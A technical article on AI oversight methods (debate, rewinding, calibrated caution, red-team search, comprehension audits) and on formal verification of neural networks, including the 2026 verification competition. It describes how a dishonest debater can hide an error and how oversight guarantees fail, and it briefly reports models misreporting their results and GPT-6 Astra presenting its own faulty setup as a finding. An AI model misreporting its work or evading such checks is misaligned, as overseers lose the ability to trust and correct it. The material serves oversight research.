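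The weakness of this scheme is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that nobody can find the error. If one of 100 subclaims is false, an opponent who has to identify it can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. In outline, their protocol works like this:

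1. The prover answers a question and breaks the case for its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.
5. The person's judgement settles the payoffs, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

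The estimator no longer has to find the error and can instead give each subclaim in the example a probability of 99%. The prover, which hasn't located the error either, can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong. If the errors were independent, the probability that 100 such subclaims would all be true is only about 37%, so the estimates still leave the whole argument in doubt.

The same move can defeat a correct argument, so the theorem needs a stability condition. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on whether its conclusion holds. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true is fragile, and would be much more robust if any 60 were enough.

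Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable subproblems can always win, which they call completeness. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's, and this is their version of soundness. The second result holds even when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejection, and some true answers that have only fragile arguments will fail. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it.)

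Soundness here is weaker than for a verifier, which never reports a false property as proved. The protocol aims for the prover to answer *almost all* questions from a given distribution correctly, so rare failures are possible. The theorem also assumes that the human judgements at the end are correct, and it covers only questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with the help of such judgements. Above all, it describes what happens when the players follow their best strategies. It does not show that training produces such players, so it cannot show that any particular model is safe.

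In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object that debate requires one of the two models to be truthful, even though the purpose of oversight is to cope with models that nobody can trust. Their alternative uses a single model whose state the operator can save and restore. The operator asks a question, rewinds the model and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The operator can make the probability of accepting a false result as small as desired.

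The method works only if changing a small fraction of the underlying judgements would not change the result. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes outside the restored state. In a test with a simple image classifier as the judge, the operator needed a median of about 76 judgements to check computations that used up to 67 million, but the problem was far simpler than the work of an AI agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

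### A limit on the average loss

Another theorem applies while an agent is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, consider an agent that chooses among several actions, one of which is always a cautious baseline such as doing nothing or asking a person. The agent gives each action *a* a score U(a) for usefulness. Several weaker overseers score the actions too, and the penalty Δ(a) adds up how far their scores for *a* differ from their scores for the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest value of

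> U(a) − λΔ(a)

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action somebody records the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1. The system then replaces λ with λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the loss rate that the operator will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the system more cautious, and harmless actions gradually relax it.

The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. After T actions,

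> average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ_T the final one. Caution can't increase for ever. Above some level the agent always takes the baseline action, and if that action is harmless the losses stop and λ falls again. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the long-run average loss is at most α.

Unlike the arithmetic of clean tests, this result needs no sampling assumption, so it holds even if circumstances change over time or an adversary chooses them. Overman and Bayati tried the method on coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent and on text games that tempt an agent into unethical choices. The loss rates came close to the targets.

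The theorem requires somebody to observe the loss after every action, so a harm that nobody notices counts as zero loss. It also requires a safe baseline, and doing nothing isn't safe for a car's emergency brake. Finally, at least one overseer has to score a harmful action differently from the baseline, because an action that they all score the same as the baseline carries no penalty, however large λ is.

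Even when all this holds, the guarantee limits only the average loss. Suppose the target is 1%, η is 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent always takes the baseline action once λ reaches 9. The average loss is then at most 2% after 1,000 actions and 1.1% after 10,000, but the first ten actions could all do harm. An operator could accept that risk for coding errors that are easy to reverse, but not where a single failure would be catastrophic.

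### The value of a failed search

Adversarial testers try to provoke failures. A single real failure is conclusive, but testers can mistake it for a grading error. When peralice first ran a benchmark for cheating on Fable 5.2, the cheating rate was close to zero in almost every setting, and the few cases the automatic grader flagged looked at first like false positives. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions with figures that differed materially from those in its code.

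A failed search never settles the question in the same way, and its value depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the system has a serious fault, and let s be the probability that the search would find the fault if there were one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after a failed search is

> q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Two teams could both start from q = 50% and truthfully report that they found no fault. If the first team's search would find nine faults in ten, its result lowers q to about 9%. If the second team's search would find only one in ten, q falls only to about 47%, and that team has learned almost nothing.

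The testers' skill, time, computing power, knowledge of the defences and access to the model's internals all affect s. A report that a red team found no failures is therefore hard to interpret if it omits these details. Repeating a search adds little if each attempt misses the same failures, as with monitors that miss the same attacks.

Testers can estimate s by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind from Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its usual monitors catch the attempt. This measures the detection rate only for planted faults, and real ones may be harder to find. The rate also applies only to the version tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to search again.

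### Harms that nobody specified

A great advantage of observation over proof is that people can recognise a failure they had never thought of. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Few people would think to write a formal rule against this beforehand, but an experienced researcher who reads the report can see what went wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 drew a graph so crowded that it failed to communicate. A proof could show that every number in the graph was correct, but there is no established formal definition of a clear graph.

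AI judges share some of this advantage, because they can assess whether a medical answer is useful or a summary is misleading without an exact definition of "useful" or "misleading". They can also examine the complete system in real use, including its effects on people. Once someone notices a new kind of failure, engineers can sometimes write a specification that excludes it.

All this depends on somebody checking carefully, which is becoming harder. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code grew while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them, but the trend fits what researchers at the companies say about their own work.

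Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. Because the auditors would examine only a sample of the work, they could detect a team that had generally lost track of what its models were doing, but might miss a single change that nobody understood.

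## How a property of a neural network is proved

Unlike an audit, a proof has to cover inputs that nobody will ever try, and this is possible because a trained neural network is a fixed calculation. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, even though no programmer wrote them. The claim to prove is the certificate's usual statement, with the network f as the system:

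> For every input x in X, the output f(x) has property P.

Verifiers of networks, like other solvers, usually prove this by showing that no counterexample exists.

Most of this research concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum y of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(y) = max(0, y). Three ReLUs are enough to find the larger of two numbers, because

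> max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Bollig keeps this structure but changes the weights to less tidy decimals. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute the maximum with small errors, but three results can't show how large the errors get on other inputs, and that isn't obvious from the weights either.

Proof is possible because each ReLU has only two states: on, where it passes its sum along unchanged, and off, where it outputs zero. For any one combination of states, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to maximise. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 ReLUs.

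### A specification for aircraft advice

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Because certified aircraft hardware has little memory, they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles describing its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies.

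Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted guarantees for the inputs between the tested ones as well. One of their specifications has this form:

> If the distance is at least a, the aircraft's own speed at least b and the intruder's speed at most c, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most t.

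Here a, b, c and t are fixed numbers. The conditions on distance and speed define X, and the limit on the score is P. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, gave these results for some of the properties:

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
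| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

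The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. After finding counterexamples in the other two rows, Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network in the last row, whose error had also shown up in simulations. They judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so that specification was stricter than the designers needed.

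None of these properties says that aircraft which follow the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Local robustness

Nobody can write a similar rule for a network that recognises animals. Bollig remarks that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius δ if it gives the same answer for every x within δ of x₀ in each coordinate.

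Katz and colleagues checked whether one ACAS Xu network's answer stayed the same for all inputs within a distance δ of each of five points. At one point, the answer was stable for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. At another, it was stable even for δ = 0.1. That proof took four hours, compared with six seconds for δ = 0.01.

A locally robust network can still give wrong answers, as a network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust. The guarantee also covers only inputs near the chosen points. Global robustness would cover every pair of neighbouring inputs, but no useful classifier can have it in the strict sense, because its answer has to change somewhere.

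*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) requires two neighbouring inputs to get the same answer only if the network is confident about both. The verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once, which is much harder than reasoning about one. The paper's tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, while the best earlier tool handled up to 15.

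### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that exact verification of ReLU networks, where the question is whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

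Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as evidence rather than the counterexample itself. The counterexample consists of real numbers, and nobody had shown that a reasonable number of digits would always suffice. With the pattern given, only linear inequalities remain, and a computer can solve those quickly.

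To show that the problem is among the hardest in NP, they translate a known hard problem into it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". In outline, the translation works like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so "not b" becomes 1 − b.
2. Each clause becomes a small calculation with one ReLU. For "a or not b or c" it is 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). This is 0 when a and c are false and b is true, and 1 for every other combination.
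3. The network adds up the results. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when all of them hold.
4. For each variable x, the network also outputs ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

The verification question is whether any input makes the total equal m and every output from step 4 equal zero. Such an input exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The original proof failed at step 4, where its calculation allowed some values other than 0 and 1.

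A counterexample to a property is easy to check by running the network on it. Deciding whether the property holds is therefore in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has short evidence that is easy to check. There may be no short proof that a counterexample doesn't exist. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a property is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

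These results concern the worst case, but Katz and colleagues found that fixing the states of about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't establish how slow the best method has to be, so researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0 every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate algorithm, found by an internal Claude model.

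Network verification is still NP-complete, because the translation from 3-SAT does not depend on the hypothesis. It is also unknown whether any NP-complete problem has a fast method (the P versus NP question).

The refutation of the ETH removes the support for some estimates of running time. One exact method lists every region of the input space in which the network is linear. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n ReLUs, the number of regions is at most on the order of n to the power hd, or about 10⁵¹ for a network the size of those in ACAS Xu. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this brute-force method is essentially optimal if the ETH is true. The method may still be optimal, but that proof no longer shows it. Their NP-hardness results, which don't depend on the ETH, include one for approximating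 a network's maximum even to within a constant factor.

A weaker hypothesis could replace much of what was lost. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The translation above uses two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so if this hypothesis holds, exact verification still takes nearly exponential time in the number of ReLUs.

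Verifiers gain nothing in practice from either algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that one family of variants of Anthropic's algorithm brings no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the method practical solvers use.

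A faster method for 3-SAT speeds up another problem only if translating that problem into 3-SAT adds few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) shows that some graph problems benefit, but several whose solutions must be connected have no known translation of this kind. Verification could face a similar obstacle, because translating a network into 3-SAT would mean writing out its arithmetic bit by bit, which could add many variables.

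### Three ways to bound one small network

Because exact answers can be so expensive, verifiers start with cheap bounds and refine them only where necessary. A network with two ReLUs shows how:

> f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

Its true maximum is 2, which it reaches whenever x₁ = 1. The two inner sums are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Interval propagation records only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and f is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose, because f could reach 4 only if both sums equalled 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval propagation misses this conflict because it ignores how y₁ and y₂ are related.

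The errors build up from layer to layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for some intermediate steps of a more precise method. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six.

The more precise method is called CROWN. It bounds each ReLU with straight lines, so that the bound still shows how the output depends on the inputs. If y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of ReLU(y) lies on or below the line joining its two end points:

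> ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l) / (u − l)

For l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

> f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and intervals don't capture this cancellation. In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line until it has a linear formula in the original inputs.

Any line λy with a slope λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU with input y, but some slopes give much tighter bounds on the output than others. In the example, a slope of 1 for both ReLUs gives only f ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while a slope of 0 gives f ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

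No choice of lines of this kind will prove that f is at most 2.5. For that, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It begins with the sign of y₁:

- If y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The line for the second gives f ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is finished.
- If y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂ exactly. With the line for the second, f is at most 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier has to split this case by the sign of y₂.
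  - If y₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If y₂ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

So f never exceeds 2. The verifier needed three final cases instead of four, because one branch closed early. In large networks, early closure makes the search feasible. For the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, an insignificant number beside the 2³⁰⁰ patterns of a single network. (Reluplex predates CROWN and uses a different method for the linear part, but it splits on ReLUs in the same way.)

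A verifier can also split the range of an input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that, with either kind of split, the verifier proves the property once it has ruled out a counterexample in every case, and refutes it as soon as it finds one.

Simply fixing the sign of a sum does not always improve the bounds. When both sums in the example are non-negative, f = 2x₁. Over the whole square this can be as low as −2, although x₁ cannot be negative in this case. A method called β-CROWN puts the missing information back. Since y₁ + y₂ is non-negative here, subtracting a positive multiple β of it from f can only lower the result, and what remains is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1,

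> f ≥ 2x₁ − (y₁ + y₂) = 2x₁ − 2x₁ = 0

The verifier sets β and the slopes automatically, and bounds thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The tool α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques. It came first in the 2026 competition for such tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

Tighter bounds can sometimes replace splitting. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that a tighter approximation, without any splits, outperformed strong branch-and-bound verifiers on its benchmarks, even though those verifiers had 150 seconds per problem. But tighter bounds take more work to calculate, so the best balance between tightening and splitting depends on the network.

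### "Unknown" and "false"

Each of these methods is sound, apart from rounding errors, so a "proved" can be trusted. They differ in what else they can settle:

| Claim | Intervals | Linear bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 4 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| f ≤ 3 | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| f ≤ 2.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Proved |
| f ≤ 1.5 | Unknown | Unknown | False: f = 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |

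The linear bounds return "unknown" for both "f ≤ 2.5", which is true, and "f ≤ 1.5", which is false. The result means only that the bounds were too loose to settle the claim. To report that a claim is false, the verifier has to produce an input that violates it. Branch and bound is complete, so it would eventually settle every claim about such a network, but users usually set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches that limit also returns "unknown".

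The competition's scoring reflects these differences. It awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner et al.). A tool that guessed would have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points overall. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

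### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the example lie between 0 and 1. The sum y₁ is then never negative, so the first ReLU is always on. Researchers call such a ReLU stable. It needs neither an approximation nor a split, and the linear bound on f falls from 3 to 2.5. Developers can add a penalty during training that pushes ReLUs to be stable over the relevant inputs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) mentions training for stability as one way to verify larger networks.

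Another approach builds the verifier's bound into the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right answer to each example, whereas this approach uses interval propagation to calculate the worst scores that any input near the example could receive, and rewards the network if the right answer would still score highest. Training gradually produces weights for which even loose intervals are enough to prove the property.

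Developers can also limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. If the right answer's score leads by a margin m, and that lead shrinks by at most L per unit of change in the input, no input change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. Froese and colleagues show that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. But an upper limit is enough for a proof, and multiplying the upper limits for each layer gives one.

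Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. A network that computes 2 ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum as f, and intervals immediately prove that its output never exceeds 2. But at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0, while f outputs 1. If the task requires f, this network is easier to verify but less accurate. Training alone does not prove the property, so someone still has to run the verifier on the finished network.

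### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to process all of a network's weights, so memory becomes an obstacle for large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer whose weights alone take up about 4 GB. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it only requires running the network many times.

Start with any classifier f and add random noise to its input. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often:

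> g(x) = the most likely value of f(x + noise)

Suppose f gives answer A to the noisy versions of x with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Then g also answers A for every input within Euclidean (straight-line) distance

> R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58.

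The formula comes from a worst case in which f answers A on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. If x with noise added stays on A's side with probability p, the boundary is at distance σ Φ⁻¹(p) from x. As an attacker moves x straight towards the boundary, the probability of A falls, reaching ½ at the boundary. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other arrangement of f's answers lets an attacker succeed with a smaller move.

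The exact value of p is unknown, so the developer estimates it from samples. The developer first uses a small batch to choose which answer to certify, then draws n fresh samples. If all of them give that answer, the same arithmetic as for clean tests shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the probability of any other answer is at most about 6.9/n. For σ = 0.25, a thousand samples that all agree support a radius of about 0.62, and 100,000 support about 0.95, so a hundred times as many samples extend the radius by only about half.

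This use of the rule is safer than most because the developer generates the noise and can ensure that the samples are independent. But each certificate still has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, so up to about ten in 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

The certificate also covers only g. The original network, f, might misclassify x itself if x lies in a small region of wrong answers that the noise nearly always misses. A company therefore gets the guarantee only if it deploys g, which means running the network many times for each answer and accepting a small risk that the vote comes out wrong.

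The choice of distance also matters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.95 covers a change of about 0.0025 in each, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The same radius allows much larger changes to a few pixels.

### Certificates for controllers

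A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation in which it next acts. Proving a property of a single output, as with the ACAS Xu networks, is therefore not enough. Engineers instead look for a function of the system's state that shows which states the system can and cannot reach.

Let F(x) be the state that follows x when the controller is in charge. A barrier function B has to satisfy three conditions:

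1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is at most zero, and no step can take it out of that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function V can be used to prove that a system settles toward a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Under mild technical conditions, the system then approaches the target.

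For example, a car might start within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and be unsafe beyond 1.5 metres. At each step the controller halves the car's distance from the centre and the wind pushes the car by up to 0.4 metres, so a car at position x, measured from the centre, moves to x/2 + w, with w between −0.4 and 0.4. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier, because a car within 1 metre of the centre will be within 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres of it after the next step. Without wind, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function because it halves at every step, but it isn't one with wind, because a gust can push a centred car away from the centre.

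If the wind can instead push the car by up to 0.6 metres, a car at 1 metre can move to 1.1, so condition 3 fails for this B. But the car is still safe, because B(x) = |x| − 1.2 meets all three conditions. A failed candidate, like an "unknown" verdict, therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Every barrier fails only if the wind can push by more than 0.75 metres, because a steady push of that strength eventually carries the car past 1.5 metres.

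For realistic systems, such functions are hard to find by hand. Engineers can instead train a second network to act as B or V, then use a verifier to check the conditions for every state in the region. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the engineers add it to the training data and try again, and the guarantee comes entirely from the final check. The example fits this scheme because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a tiny ReLU network.

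That check covers the controller, the certificate and the equations of motion together, and the equations are often nonlinear. *Closing the Loop* develops a branch-and-bound method for such systems. The result applies to a real car only as far as F correctly describes the car's steering and the wind.

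## Which networks and properties have been verified so far

Researchers have tested their verifiers against one another every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Most of its problems concern image classifiers, controllers and other networks that are small by today's standards. The competition does not include large language models, about which researchers have proved much narrower claims in separate papers.

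### The 2026 competition

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool themselves on machines that cost the same to rent. They group related problems into benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with a thousand problems counts no more than one with twelve. The main track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for.

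The competition has grown quickly. In 2025, eight teams entered and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools took part in the competition, and its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and settled almost as many problems. The third tool scored 1,813.6.

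Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It mostly combines known techniques, such as bound propagation and branch and bound, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results. Bak had written an earlier verifier and is one of the competition's organisers, so an expert was directing the AI. Even so, Vibecheck nearly matched a tool that draws on years of published research.

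The 94% is weak evidence of how many of the networks in general use a verifier could handle. Almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 units and classify sentences that another model has already turned into numbers. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although it made several of them harder by leaving out problems that its own basic method could settle.

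SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, gives a measure of how many of the problems were easy. The tool looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and never splits a problem into cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On these benchmarks, simple methods could usually find a failure if there was one, but most proofs that no failure existed required more sophisticated methods.

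Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. These problems include a property that took Reluplex about 110 hours in 2017, when Reluplex still could not settle it for four of the 45 networks. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

### Why size is a poor guide

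The largest network in the competition has more than a million times as many parameters as the smallest, but it did not give the winner the most trouble. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks, in order of size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that each property covers | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller with a Lyapunov function | 275 | A region of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
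| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A region of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to all of one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes to all of one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

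VGG-16, the largest, is an image classifier from 2014. Its 18 properties cover changes to a particular picture, ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, most of the network's ReLUs stay on or stay off for every allowed change, so the verifier has few cases to consider. With an ordinary digital picture, this case could even be tested exhaustively, because a pixel has about 16.8 million possible colours and a computer that classified a thousand pictures a second could try them all in under five hours.

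The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. A vision transformer applies the architecture of language models to pieces of an image instead of pieces of text. The two networks in this benchmark were limited to two and three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of pictures correctly. Each property lets all 3,072 input values change by one brightness step. The winner settled 123 of the 200 problems within the 100 seconds allowed for each.

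The designers had removed the problems that simple bounds could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample, so the 61.5% is not a success rate for ordinary pictures. Removing the problems with known counterexamples also means that a tool that wrongly reports a proof is unlikely to be caught. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here deserves little weight.

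A problem also counts as settled when a tool shows that the property is false. The best of the traffic-sign classifiers recognises 96% of German road signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them.

The most complete guarantees are for controllers with few inputs. One benchmark tests whether a safety certificate, similar to the barrier functions described earlier, holds for every state in the controller's operating range. Only two to six numbers describe each state, so a verifier can cover the whole range. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. For image classifiers, each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one chosen image.

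### The price of certifiability

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given radius alters the answer. At a radius of 2/255, each colour value can change by up to two brightness steps, which people would rarely notice. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six networks trained with interval bounds to make them easier to verify. Four classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and two classify images from TinyImageNet into 200.

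| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

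The network in the first row classifies about 83.5% of the images correctly, but the verifier certified only 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%. So for at least 10.9% of the images, the network gives the right answer but a barely visible change can make it wrong.

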